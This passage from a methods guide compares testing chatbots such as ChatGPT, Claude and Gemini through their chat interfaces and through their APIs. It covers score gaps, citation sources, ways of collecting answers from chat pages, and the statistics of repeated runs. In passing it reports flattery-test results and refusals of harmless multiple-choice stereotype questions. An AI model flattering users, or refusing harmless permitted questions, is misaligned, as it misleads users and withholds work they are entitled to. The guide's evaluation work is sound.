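The two studies also disagree about GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ, although both used the API alias "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". Wang and colleagues found that the chat interface scored about 2.5 points higher than the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found that it scored 2.8 points lower with search off. The 2.8-point difference is borderline significant, so it may be due to chance. The studies also used different questions, and Wang and colleagues had Enterprise accounts, whereas Encarnación and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in. Accuracy through both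 the chat interface and the API was about 10 points or more higher in Wang and colleagues' study, which is much larger than the gap between interface and API in either study. A tester therefore can't rely on an earlier study to predict whether the chat interface or the API will score higher, even if that study used the same model and benchmark.

### Rankings and repeated answers

The gap between API and chat scores was not the same for every model, which matters because many published results are about which model is best. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems by API score and again by chat score. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

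The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. The MMLU selection has 96 questions, so each question is worth about one percentage point. With scores this close, the rankings would probably change somewhat between two batches of API runs too, which partly explains the low average correlation.

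A larger API lead can also disappear in the chat interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on WinoGrande by 5.1 points through the API, but Haiku scored slightly higher in the chat interface (89.0% against 88.3%). An API lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence for choosing between two chat products.

Answers were also less stable in the chat interfaces, where average test–retest agreement was 94.8%, compared with 96.9% through the API. Most of this gap came from ChatGPT. Agreement for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 90.9% in the chat interface and 96.5% through the API, and for GPT 5.3 Instant it was 91.2% and 95.0%. For the five Claude and Gemini systems, the difference was between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points.

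Answers to the same question vary within both the API and the chat product, so the two would sometimes disagree even if they worked identically. Encarnación and colleagues measured this disagreement by counting how often two answers to the same question selected different options when both came from the API, when both came from the chat product, and when one came from each.

| Benchmark and search setting | Two API answers differ | Two chat answers differ | One of each differ |
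|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 8.9% | 10.0% | 13.0% |
| BBQ, search on | 12.8% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 4.3% | 8.2% | 10.3% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 8.7% | 5.9% | 11.3% |

With search off, asking each BBQ question once through the chat product and once through the API would produce different answers to 13% of the questions. Asking twice through the same route would produce different answers to about 9% or 10%, so changing the route added roughly three or four percentage points. A tester who made only the first comparison might wrongly attribute the full 13% to the route.

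### Style, medical advice and refusals

Multiple-choice scores don't measure most of what a chatbot writes. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared full answers to 50 health questions that patients had posted on an online medical consultation site. They asked each question three times through each route, using GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

| Average per answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, chat | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, chat |
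|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Answers that ask the user for more information | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.7% | 52.0% |
| Answers that contain "I can't" or "I cannot" about the model's own role | 10.0% | 6.0% | 42.0% | 24.7% |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's, used more lists and asked the user for more information. With GPT-5.4, all three differences reversed. The difference in length also reversed if we exclude the short introduction that ChatGPT displayed before GPT-5.4's answers. Without it, ChatGPT's answers averaged 380 words.

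Pu and colleagues conclude that the effects of the access route vary across model versions. But they tested GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and web search, and GPT-5.3 with neither, so the settings, rather than the version, may have reversed the effects. Either way, a tester could not have used the GPT-5.3 results to correct an API test of GPT-5.4.

The medical content differed less. Pu and colleagues listed the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer mentioned beyond those in the question. For each pair of answers, they divided the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. If each answer mentions four items and they share one, the overlap is 1/7, or 14%. For GPT-5.3, the average overlap was 65.3% between two answers from the same route and 61.5% between answers from different routes. For GPT-5.4, the averages were 61.9% and 58.6%. The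 route had no significant effect on the level of care that the answers named, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

This is fairly reassuring for a tester who wants to know which topics a chatbot raises, but less so for one assessing the quality of its advice, because the measure counts what an answer mentions. Two answers that name emergency care would match even if one told the user to go immediately and the other told them to go only if the pain got worse.

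Some features of the product are not available through the API. Pu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that handles personal health questions and can use connected medical records. They selected it manually for each of the 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. A tester using the API could not have discovered this, and it could matter to a parent asking about a sick child.

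The API may also produce too little text for some tests. On SafetyBench with search off, Encarnación and colleagues found that 39.1% of API answers consisted only of the selected option, compared with 1.5% of chat answers. Researchers studying how well a chatbot explains its answers would have nothing to grade in many API responses unless the prompt asked for an explanation.

Encarnación and colleagues found only six refusals among their 4,812 answers. All six were on BBQ with search off and involved four questions, three of which were refused in just one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if resubmitting a question gets around it. That may be true for dangerous requests, but refusing BBQ's multiple-choice questions about stereotypes does not protect anyone. Six refusals are also too few to show whether one route refuses more often.

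### Which web sources the answers cite

The chat product and the API often cite different web pages. Encarnación and colleagues ran each three times with search on, pooled the pages cited within the answers, and found that on average only 4% appeared in both. They conclude that API answers are not a valid substitute for chat answers in a study of citations.

That 4% needs a comparison with how much the citations vary within a single route. Pu and colleagues provide one for GPT-5.4. Two answers from the same route shared only about 17% of their pages, and answers from different routes shared 11%. For whole websites, the figures were 39% and 30%. The route clearly made a difference, but most of the mismatch would have occurred anyway. (The percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable, because Pu and colleagues compared individual answers.)

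A study of which sources a chatbot favours overall can average out this variation by collecting many answers. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* (Schatto-Eckrodt et al., 2025) compared the news sources in ChatGPT's web interface and the API, particularly publishers with licensing agreements. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the study analysed more than 24,000 answers to questions about news in German-speaking countries over five weeks.

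The Decoder reports large differences between the sources cited in the web interface and those cited through the API. Two news sites owned by Axel Springer, a licensing partner of OpenAI, made up about 13% of references in the web interface but 2% through the API. One of them, welt.de, was the most cited source in the web interface and ranked 61st through the API. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6% of sources in the web interface and 12.2% through the API, which relied more on encyclopedias such as Wikipedia and on niche sites.

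Someone who used the API to test whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI's commercial partners would have found little sign of it. The chat results are consistent with such a preference but do not prove that the licensing deal caused it. The web interface may have used a different search system that ranks large news sites higher in general, which would also help explain the greater share of public broadcasters.

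### Making the API imitate the chat interface

If the API could be set up to behave like the chat product, a tester would not have to choose between them. Wang and colleagues added circulating system prompts to API requests for five systems, partly to see whether they could make the API behave this way.

The prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the chat interfaces, lowering its average test–retest agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, compared with 94.8% in the chat interfaces. But equally inconsistent systems can still give different answers, and the scores on individual benchmarks did not match.

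Wang and colleagues report that the average size of the accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The 45 individual results in their appendix give averages of 3.8 points before and 4.2 after. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but neither pair of figures shows a meaningful improvement.

An overall average of the same 45 results could mislead a tester. If gaps in opposite directions cancel out, the API's lead falls from 3.4 points to about 0.5. The prompts lowered the API's scores overall, but often on the wrong benchmarks or by the wrong amount. GPT 5.3 Instant's API score on HellaSwag ended up 28 points below its chat interface score, while GPT 5.4 Thinking's API score on WinoGrande remained almost 18 points above. On the flattery test, the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's API score, moving it further from the chat interface's 68.1%.

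The imitation worked best for Gemini 3 Flash in fast mode. Its WinoGrande score fell from 97.0% to 92.2%, close to the chat interface's 92.0%, and its AA-Omniscience score fell from 63.1% to 55.5%, compared with 53.3% in the chat interface. Hidden instructions may therefore explain much of the gap for this system on these two benchmarks, although on the flattery test the prompted score fell well below the chat score.

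Changing the sampling and reasoning settings did not reproduce the chat results either, but this experiment changed one setting at a time and covered only BBQ and HellaSwag, where the gaps were fairly small. It therefore provides little evidence about the large gaps on WinoGrande and AITA. Wang and colleagues also had no circulating system prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 28-point gap in its flattery score remains unexplained.

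A better imitation may be possible, especially for someone who knows the real system prompt and settings. Without that information, a tester has to collect chat answers to check whether an imitation is accurate.

### Whether both routes use the same model

Some or all of the gap in these studies could come from comparing two different models, because outsiders cannot verify which model version a chat interface uses. Wang and colleagues call this a central limitation.

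Submitting the questions at the same time guards against drift during the study, but the chat product and the API may have used different versions from the start. The checks on accounts and on fresh conversations don't rule this out either, because every account could have received one version while the API used another.

Some of the matches between app and API models are more doubtful than others. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, Wang and colleagues used a snapshot dated March 5, 2026, but collected data until late May, so the version in ChatGPT might have changed by then. For Gemini, they matched the app's "Fast" and "Thinking" modes with low and high reasoning levels in the API. An incorrect match could have caused part of the gap between app and API scores, though changing the reasoning level moved Gemini's scores by only 0.7 points on BBQ and HellaSwag.

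The match for GPT 5.3 Instant has better support. OpenAI offers an API alias for the model in ChatGPT, and Encarnación and colleagues cite its page under the title "GPT-5.3 Instant Model Used in ChatGPT". The two routes still gave different results for this model. The average gap was 2.4 points in the study by Wang and colleagues, and Encarnación and colleagues found gaps of 2.8 and 2.6 points with search off. If different versions explained everything, there should be almost no gap, so this is moderate evidence that something besides the model version matters. It is not conclusive, because it relies on OpenAI's own description, and the two ChatGPT-5 routes in the study of delusional conversations also had a documented match.

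Given this objection, these studies can't show that hidden instructions, filters or anything else in the chat interface made the same model perform worse. They also can't show that a performance gap will last, since a provider could remove a version mismatch with its next update.

The objection does not affect the more practical finding that API scores often failed to predict the scores of the product people were using. Someone who reads an API result to learn what ChatGPT will do can't verify that the versions match either. If they differ, that is another reason to test the product directly.

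Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health chatbots to offer researchers an API that reproduces the consumer product. Such an API would remove much of the conflict between control and realism. Someone independent would still need to check that it matches the product, because otherwise testers would again be relying on the company's word.

### Matching the route to the claim

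The basic rule is to test whatever the claim is about. Testing a claim about what ChatGPT users see requires answers from ChatGPT, while testing a claim about a model under stated conditions requires the API. The table applies this rule to some common claims.

| Claim | Route | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT often gives wrong answers to these questions" | Chat interface | The result applies to a particular date, plan and search setting |
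| "This model can answer these questions" | API, with a fixed snapshot | The write-up should name the model and settings, not the chat product |
| "Rewording the question changes the answer" | API | Everything except the wording can stay the same, but the effect may differ in the product |
| "ChatGPT favours certain news sites" | Chat interface | Sources vary between runs, so the test needs many answers |
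| "Model A is better than Model B" | The route through which people will use them | A narrow lead may not carry over to the other route |

Testing claims about personalisation also requires the chat interface. Fedorinina and colleagues put psychological questionnaires to models through APIs, but ran a separate experiment to see whether chatbots come to resemble their users. Fifteen people filled in the questionnaires and then gave them to a chatbot they had used for more than six months. The researchers could not have tested this through API requests without the users' histories.

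Testing the right interface may not be enough to support a study's conclusion. Each person's scores correlated with their chatbot's, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.88. But people's profiles tend to resemble one another, so a chatbot that answered like an average person would correlate with most of its users without adapting to any of them. A better test would check whether each chatbot resembled its own user more than it resembled the other 14 users.

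Testers who want to use a large set of questions and still draw a conclusion about the product can run the full set through the API, then run a random sample of it several times through both the API and the chat product. The repeated runs let them separate differences between the two routes from ordinary variation between runs. If the routes disagree no more often than two runs of the same route, and their scores are close enough to support the same conclusion, the API results are reasonable evidence about the product at that time. Otherwise, testers should report the two routes separately and present the full-set results as applying only to the API.

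The sample should cover each behaviour that the claim mentions. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93.0% on MMLU through both the chat product and the API, but its results on flattery differed by 28 points, which a test of knowledge questions alone would have missed.

When a tester has time for only one route and the claim is about users, a small chat test is usually better than a large API test. More API questions reduce the random error in the API score, but not the difference between the API and the product. With thousands more posts, a tester could have measured Haiku's 72.6% on the API very precisely without learning about the 44.2% on Claude's website.

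## Running a test through the chat interface

A tester using a chat interface has to set the conditions through menus and save each answer from a web page, and can easily get either step wrong without noticing. The procedure below combines the methods of Wang et al., Pu et al., Kirgis et al. and Encarnación et al.

1. Write down the claim, the product and the model's name in the menu, and read the release notes.
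2. Choose the type of account and the plan that match the claim.
3. Turn off memory, custom instructions and tools, unless the claim is about them.
4. Open a new conversation for every item.
5. Alternate between the conditions in a comparison, or submit them at the same time.
6. Save the whole visible answer.
7. Score every condition by the same rules.

### The claim, the version and the account

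A precise claim settles most of the later choices in a test. "ChatGPT gives unsafe advice about chest pain" leaves nearly all of them open, but a tester could narrow it to "On the free plan, with memory off, ChatGPT fails to recommend emergency care in at least 10% of its answers to these 50 questions", which specifies the account type, the memory setting and the rule for marking answers.

The tester usually can't name the exact model version, but the collection dates narrow it down. Pu and colleagues collected their main ChatGPT answers between April 1 and April 22, 2026, after OpenAI's last announced update to GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16 and before it released its next family of models on April 23. A tester can't know when the next release will come, so it helps to keep the collection period short and to check the release notes again at the end. Encarnación and colleagues collected all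 their answers within a week.

The type of account limits what a test can show. Encarnación and colleagues stayed logged out, which avoided account memory and custom instructions but limited them to the default model for logged-out visitors. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT on the Enterprise plan, which OpenAI sells to organisations, so their ChatGPT results are weaker evidence about what people see on the free plan or on Plus, a paid consumer plan.

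Wang and colleagues also rotated their runs across three to five accounts per provider. If one account is part of a provider's experiment, rotation limits the effect to that account's runs. But when each run comes from a single account, an unusual run could be due to either the account or the day. A tester can separate the two by splitting every run between two accounts and swapping the halves next time, so that account A gets items 1 to 50 in the first run and items 51 to 100 in the second. With either method, the record of each answer should include which account was used.

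### Settings and conversations

Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of its memory. ChatGPT Health did not offer temporary chats, so there they asked each question in a separate conversation, which they deleted as soon as they had saved the answer. This control is weaker because it relies on the deletion taking full effect before the next question.

A test with memory off shows how the product behaves for a new user. Pu and colleagues point out that memory, connected medical records and earlier messages could widen the differences they found. If the claim is about long-term users, turning these features off removes part of what the tester wants to study.

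A browser profile holds cookies, logins and other website data. Wang and colleagues created a new profile for each browser session in a run so that data stored in one run couldn't affect the next. They kept each profile for the whole run because the account had to stay logged in. Their software was designed to open a new conversation and select the model again before every question. Someone testing by hand can do the same, checking the model menu each time in case the selection has returned to the default.

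Search is harder to control in a product such as Gemini, where Wang and colleagues could only ask the model not to use it. They put the same request in their API prompts, which keeps the comparison fair, but few ordinary users begin a question this way. A tester who can't turn search off should check every saved page for citations or a search label, report how many answers show signs of a search, and give the results with and without those answers. The tester has to do this before cleaning the text, because cleaning can remove those signs. Wang and colleagues' cleaning step removed citation buttons and tool labels.

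The tester should also check that the page has not turned a long prompt into a file attachment. Each prompt in Wang and colleagues' science test, for example, had 25 worked examples before the question.

### Keeping drift out of a comparison

Suppose a tester wants to know whether ChatGPT answers politely worded questions better than blunt ones. The tester asks 100 polite questions on Monday and the 100 blunt versions on Thursday. On Wednesday, OpenAI releases an update that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% for both wordings. The blunt wording will appear to score 10 points higher. If the tester instead asks half of each set on each day, both wordings will score about 75%.

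Submitting the questions at the same time, as Wang and colleagues did, gives closer control. Their software waited until every session was ready, so one slow session could delay the rest. A person working by hand can alternate between the conditions and change which one goes first.

This protects only the conditions that the tester collects together. On HellaSwag, Wang and colleagues collected answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 in mid-March, but from Claude Haiku 4.5 and both GPT models on May 24. They had replaced some runs that lacked an instruction to answer with a single letter, which may explain the later date. Each system's chat and API answers came from the same period, so the delay does not affect the gap between the two routes. But a ranking of the systems on HellaSwag compares products tested about ten weeks apart.

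Pu and colleagues had a similar problem when comparing ChatGPT Health with standard ChatGPT. On the same 42 questions, ChatGPT Health asked users for more information 11 percentage points more often, but they tested standard ChatGPT in April and ChatGPT Health in August. OpenAI's release notes listed no update to GPT-5.3 Instant in between, but an unannounced one is possible. GPT-5.3 Instant was still available in ChatGPT in August, so retesting standard ChatGPT then would have given a cleaner comparison.

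### Saving what the user saw

The way a tester copies an answer can change the result. Pu and colleagues used ChatGPT's copy button to collect answers from GPT-5.3 Instant, but with GPT-5.4 Thinking the button left out the short introduction before the main answer, so they selected the full text by hand. A tester who relied on the button would have reported that ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the API's, when the text that users saw was longer.

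A button that works for one model may fail for another. Before collecting the full set, the tester should compare several saved answers from each model with the screen, from the first line to the last.

When ChatGPT searches the web, it can list extra sources in a side panel that the user has to open. Encarnación and colleagues recorded both the panel and the citations in the text. The API returned only the citations in the text, so they used only those to measure how much the sources from the chat interface and the API overlapped. Copying only the text would miss the panel's sources, but counting them in a comparison with the API would give the chat interface an advantage unrelated to how it writes.

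Saving the page too early can cut an answer short. Wang and colleagues' software checked the page twice a second and waited for two separate signs that the answer was complete. It then saved the entire page, leaving the text to be extracted later. If the extraction rules are wrong, the researchers can correct them and process the saved pages again, whereas asking the chatbot again might produce a different answer. Someone working by hand can save the page from the browser's menu. A link to the conversation is a poor substitute because it may stop working, as many links did in the study of personalised accounts.

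Most scoring requires plain text. Converting the saved page removes the buttons, labels and formatting that distinguish chat answers from API answers, which makes it harder for human markers to guess which kind they are reading. The tester should also keep the original page, because formatting can be part of the result. Pu and colleagues counted headings, lists and emojis before removing the formatting.

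### Retries, refusals and scoring

Chat products sometimes stall, so a tester needs a rule for handling stalls before starting. If no answer appeared within 90 seconds, Wang and colleagues' software refreshed the page once. If the answer was still incomplete after ten minutes, the software opened a new conversation and asked again. It counted a refusal as an answer and did not retry.

The rule about refusals matters because a short refusal can look like a fault. If Encarnación and colleagues had asked again after every refusal, nearly all of the few refusals they found would probably have disappeared.

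All conditions should go through the same scoring steps, including the handling of unscorable answers. Wang and colleagues excluded these from their accuracy figures. Only 71 of their 102,048 answers were unscorable, but about 20 of those came from GPT 5.3 Instant in ChatGPT on BBQ, compared with about seven from the same model through the API. Counting them as wrong would probably reduce ChatGPT's lead on BBQ from about 2.5 points to little more than one. Whether unscorable answers should count as wrong depends on the claim, but the number in each condition should always appear beside the scores.

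Automated scoring also needs a human check. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 scored answers and disagreed with their software on 17. On all but one of their tests, they reviewed only answers that the software had marked wrong or could not read. Such a review can find right answers that the software marked wrong, but not wrong answers that it marked right. Reviewing a random sample of answers from each condition would find both kinds of error.

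### By hand or by software

Copying answers by hand is realistic for a small test. Pu and colleagues collected 300 answers from standard ChatGPT this way, which would take about ten hours at two minutes per answer. At the same pace, copying the roughly 51,000 chat answers that Wang and colleagues collected by software would take about 1,700 hours.

Even a few long conversations take a lot of work to run through the chat interface. Kirgis and colleagues ran only 28, but these required 560 rounds of copying and pasting. They attribute their study's limitations, including its small sample, to this more labour-intensive method.

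People tend to make scattered mistakes, such as skipping a question or forgetting to open a new conversation. Some of these mistakes show up only in the totals. Kirgis and colleagues' analysis of how well their graders agreed covers 1,136 turns, but 56 conversations of 20 turns each should contain 1,120. The source of the extra 16 is unclear, though they are too few to affect the main results. A tester can catch such discrepancies early by labelling each saved answer with its item, run and condition, and counting the answers before scoring them.

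Software is more likely than a person to make the same mistake on every item. If a provider redesigns its page, a program may save the wrong part of it thousands of times, where a person would notice at once. Someone should therefore watch the first few items of each run. Software also takes time to build and maintain. Encarnación and colleagues report that even their short collection period required extra engineering to keep the sessions stable.

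Wang and colleagues warn that a provider's terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research, and that others who want to repeat their work may face legal or practical barriers. They released their collection software with guidance on limiting the rate of requests and complying with terms and laws. The release makes their method easier to inspect, but it doesn't give others permission to use the software on a particular product.

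A tester should read each product's current terms before choosing a method, and ask the provider about anything unclear. If the terms forbid automation, the tester can collect a smaller sample by hand or seek the provider's agreement. Asking 50 questions three times in one product takes about five hours by hand, so many tests do not need software. If a provider blocks an automated session, the tester should stop. Wang and colleagues' software ended any session that a provider blocked.

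The load on the provider also matters. Wang and colleagues capped their rate of questions and paused for two hours whenever they reached a provider's limit. Encarnación and colleagues spaced out their requests and collected only as many answers as they needed.

### A record of one answer

The record below is an invented example for a test of whether ChatGPT answers basic nutrition questions correctly. "Observed" means the tester set or saw the detail directly. "Assumed" means the tester has a reason to believe it but cannot confirm it. "Unknowable" means an outsider cannot reliably find it out, although the provider could.

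| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Item and run | Nutrition question 17, run 2 | Observed |
| Date and time | June 3, 2026, 14:12 UTC | Observed |
| Product | ChatGPT website, Chrome, new browser profile | Observed |
| Account | Test account B, Plus plan | Observed |
| Model in the menu | GPT-5.5 Instant | Observed |
| Exact model version | The version from the May 28 update, the latest in the release notes | Assumed |
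| Routing | No switch to another model; the page showed none | Assumed |
| Experiment group | – | Unknowable |
| Memory and custom instructions | Both off; temporary chat | Observed |
| Personal information in the model's input | None | Assumed |
| Earlier messages | None; new conversation | Observed |
| Question | "Which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy?", typed, no attachment | Observed |
| System prompt | – | Unknowable |
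| Temperature | – | Unknowable |
| Search setting | Off | Observed |
| Search used | No; the page showed no citations or search label | Assumed |
| Answer | Full text and saved page, file 017-2-B | Observed |
| Filtering before display | – | Unknowable |
| Retries | None | Observed |
| Score | Correct; the answer names vitamin C | Observed |

Memory and search each have two rows, one for the setting and one for its effect. The tester saw that memory was off, but only OpenAI can confirm that no personal information reached the model. Recording "no personalisation" as a fact would hide that the tester inferred it from the setting.

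Some entries would differ for another product. In a Claude chat where Anthropic's published system prompt applies, the tester could enter the published version and mark it "assumed". For Gemini, if search could not be turned off, the tester would enter the search setting as "on; prompt asked the model not to search".

A second tester can copy the observed settings but has to check whether the assumptions still hold. If the second tester's answers differ, those assumptions are a good place to start looking for the cause. An assumption can also turn out later to have been wrong. For example, if OpenAI announced in July that it had changed GPT-5.5 Instant on June 2, the model version entry would need correcting, and the recorded times could be used to identify which answers came after the change.

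## How many repeats are needed and how to read a difference

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 200 questions once each, and it gets 180 right (90%). The tester then asks the same questions more bluntly, and the chatbot gets 174 right (87%). The wording may have caused the drop, but two runs with the same wording can also differ by a few points.

One answer per question can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show how consistent each answer is. A chatbot that always gets the same 180 of the 200 items right would score exactly 90% on every run, so a three-point drop would mean that something had changed. A chatbot with a 90% chance of getting each item right would also average 90%, but its score could easily drop three points by chance.

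A model's total score can also stay steady between runs while its answers to individual questions change. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, but it chose the same option at least nine times out of ten on only half the questions. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was consistent on 94% of the questions at the same temperature, so the problem may be smaller for the models behind current chat products.

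Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that developers can work on failures that recur on the same tasks, but not on failures that move to different tasks in every run. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in their own tests of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

### From agreement to a standard error

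The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the scores on a test with 90% accuracy have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Part of this variance comes from some items being harder than others (variance between items), and part from the same item getting different results in different runs (variance within items).

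If the chatbot gets an item right with probability p, the within-item variance is p(1 − p) and the expected test–retest agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Averaging this agreement over all items gives the overall agreement, A, so the average within-item variance is (1 − A)/2.

In the example, let A be 0.95, close to the average that Wang and colleagues measured in chat interfaces. The within-item variance is then 0.05/2, or 0.025, which leaves a between-item variance of 0.065.

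The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an average. To calculate it, the tester divides the variance by the number of items and takes the square root. With one run, it is √(0.09/200), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so here it is roughly 86% to 94%.

Averaging five runs divides the within-item variance by five, from 0.025 to 0.005, but leaves the between-item variance of 0.065 unchanged. The standard error becomes √(0.07/200), or 1.9 points. An unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 1.8. Asking 1,000 different questions once takes the same number of answers as asking 200 questions five times but would cut the standard error to 0.9.

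Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) draws on established methods from other sciences to set out formulas that many evaluators now use. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, so two-thirds of the variance is within items. Two runs then cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. In the 200-item example, extra runs could cut it by at most 28%.

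A tester needs at least two runs to measure A, and the estimate is imprecise when the test has few items. If two runs of 200 items agree on 95% of them, the true agreement could plausibly be from 92% to 98%, which puts the within-item variance between 0.01 and 0.04.

Lowering the temperature is not a good substitute for repetition. If Miller's items were true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero would make the model's answer to each one always right or always wrong. The total variance of a single run would stay the same, but it would all come from differences between items, which repeats can't reduce. The score may change too. If the items' chances of being answered correctly were spread evenly from one-third to 1, the change in temperature alone would raise accuracy from 67% to 75%.

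### Comparing two conditions on the same items

Repeats are more useful when a tester compares two conditions, such as two wordings or two access routes, on the same items. In this paired comparison, the tester subtracts one condition's score from the other's on each item and averages the differences. If each item is equally difficult in both conditions, the variance between items cancels out.

Only the within-item variance remains, which is 0.025 for each condition. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05/200), or 1.6 points. With five runs each, it is √(0.01/200), or 0.7 points. If the tester treated the two scores as if they came from different questions, the standard errors would be 3.0 and 2.6 points.

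The three-point drop for blunt wording is therefore 1.9 standard errors with one run each, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (1.96). The same drop across five runs each would be more than four standard errors, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

The assumption of equal difficulty fails when a condition affects some items more than others. Web search might correct an answer about a recent event but worsen an answer to a logic puzzle. A hidden system prompt might change only the medical answers.

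Suppose the blunt wording changes eight items from always right to always wrong, changes two from always wrong to always right, and has no effect on the other 190. Accuracy still falls by three points, but the item-by-item differences now have a variance of 0.049 that more repeats can't remove. The table shows standard errors in percentage points for both versions of the example.

| Runs per condition | Score in one condition | Difference, items equally difficult | Difference, ten items change |
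|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

If ten questions change, a three-point drop isn't statistically significant even with ten runs. The wording clearly matters for those ten questions, but a new set of 200 might contain more that improve and fewer that get worse.

The safer method, which doesn't assume equal difficulty, is to average each item's runs within each condition, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the spread of the 200 differences. That spread includes any variation in the effect between items.

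A tester can use the same quantities to plan the size of a study. For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items should be about 7.85 times the variance of the item differences, divided by the square of the difference. If the items are equally difficult, detecting a three-point difference takes about 436 items with one run per condition or 87 items with five runs, and either plan needs about 435 answers per condition. If the effect varies as in the ten-item example, it takes about 864 items with one run or 515 items with five runs, and the five-run plan needs nearly 2,600 answers per condition. In that case, adding new items is a much better use of the tester's time than repeating existing ones.

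Miller uses this formula to recommend that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969. But through an arithmetic slip, the example gives the differences between the two models' scores a variance of 1/9. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so the differences also have a variance of 1/12, and the example needs about 727 questions.

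Encarnación and colleagues designed their comparison of ChatGPT and the API to detect a standard "small" effect, which required at least 197 questions per benchmark. On BBQ, where the API's accuracy was 82%, an effect of that size would be a drop to about 74%. The gap they found was under three points, so a borderline result isn't surprising.

### Disagreement within and between conditions

Average scores can miss changes that cancel out, but comparing disagreement within and between conditions reveals them.

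If a chatbot answers an item correctly with probability p in one condition and q in the other, the expected disagreement between conditions exceeds the average disagreement within them by (p − q)². In the ten-item example, two runs with the same wording disagree on 5% of items. Two runs with different wordings disagree on 10%, and the extra five percentage points come entirely from the ten items that changed.

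Encarnación and colleagues made this comparison for the two access routes. On BBQ with search off, between-route disagreement was about 3.5 points higher than the average within a route. If the accuracy gap of 2.8 points had applied evenly to every question, it would have added less than 0.1 points of disagreement. The route therefore seems to have had much larger effects on some questions than on others, which is the situation in which the equal-difficulty formula gives too small a standard error. (They counted changes in the selected option, including changes from one wrong option to another, so the calculation is only approximate.)

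Across both benchmarks and search settings, the estimated odds of disagreement were 1.51 times as high between routes as within them (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.92). This interval may be somewhat too narrow because the statistical model accounts for pairs that share a question but not for pairs that share an answer. With three answers from each route, every answer belongs to five pairs.

A permutation test avoids this problem. The tester shuffles the condition labels among the answers to each item, recalculates the extra disagreement, and repeats this thousands of times. If shuffled labels rarely produce as much extra disagreement as the real ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

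### Related items and unusual runs

The formulas so far treat each item as a separate piece of evidence, but many tests contain clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A chatbot that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

Suppose the 200 items are 50 facts, each in four equally difficult wordings. The variance between items is then divided by 50 instead of 200, so the standard error with one run is √(0.065/50 + 0.025/200), or 3.8 points. The ordinary formula would still give 2.1 points.

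Miller found that allowing for clusters greatly increased the standard error in some tests of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which puts the same maths problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.51. The size of the correction depends on how similar the results within a cluster are, and a write-up should give the number of clusters as well as the number of items.

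Repeated answers to one item also form a cluster. A tester who treats five runs of 200 items as 1,000 independent answers would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points when the correct figure is 1.9. Replies within a long conversation are clustered too. In the study of delusional conversations, the 280 replies for each model and access route came from only 14 conversations, so 14 is the better guide to how much evidence there was.

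Whole runs can also be clusters if something affects every answer in a run. Wang and colleagues report two different standard errors for GPT 5.4 Thinking's 19-point gap on WinoGrande. One is 1.6 points, which comes from a statistical model of the individual answers and implies a gap of roughly 16 to 22 points. The other is 4.9 points, which comes from the spread between the five runs and, with so few runs, implies a gap of roughly 5 to 33 points. The wider range is more credible because the narrower one is calculated on the assumption that runs differ only by chance in individual answers.

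Test–retest agreement is a simple check for this problem. In the 200-item example, the scores of repeated runs should have a standard deviation of about √(0.025/200), or 1.1 points. If the scores vary much more than that, the tester should look for a change in the account, the settings or the model before averaging them.

### The same questions or similar ones

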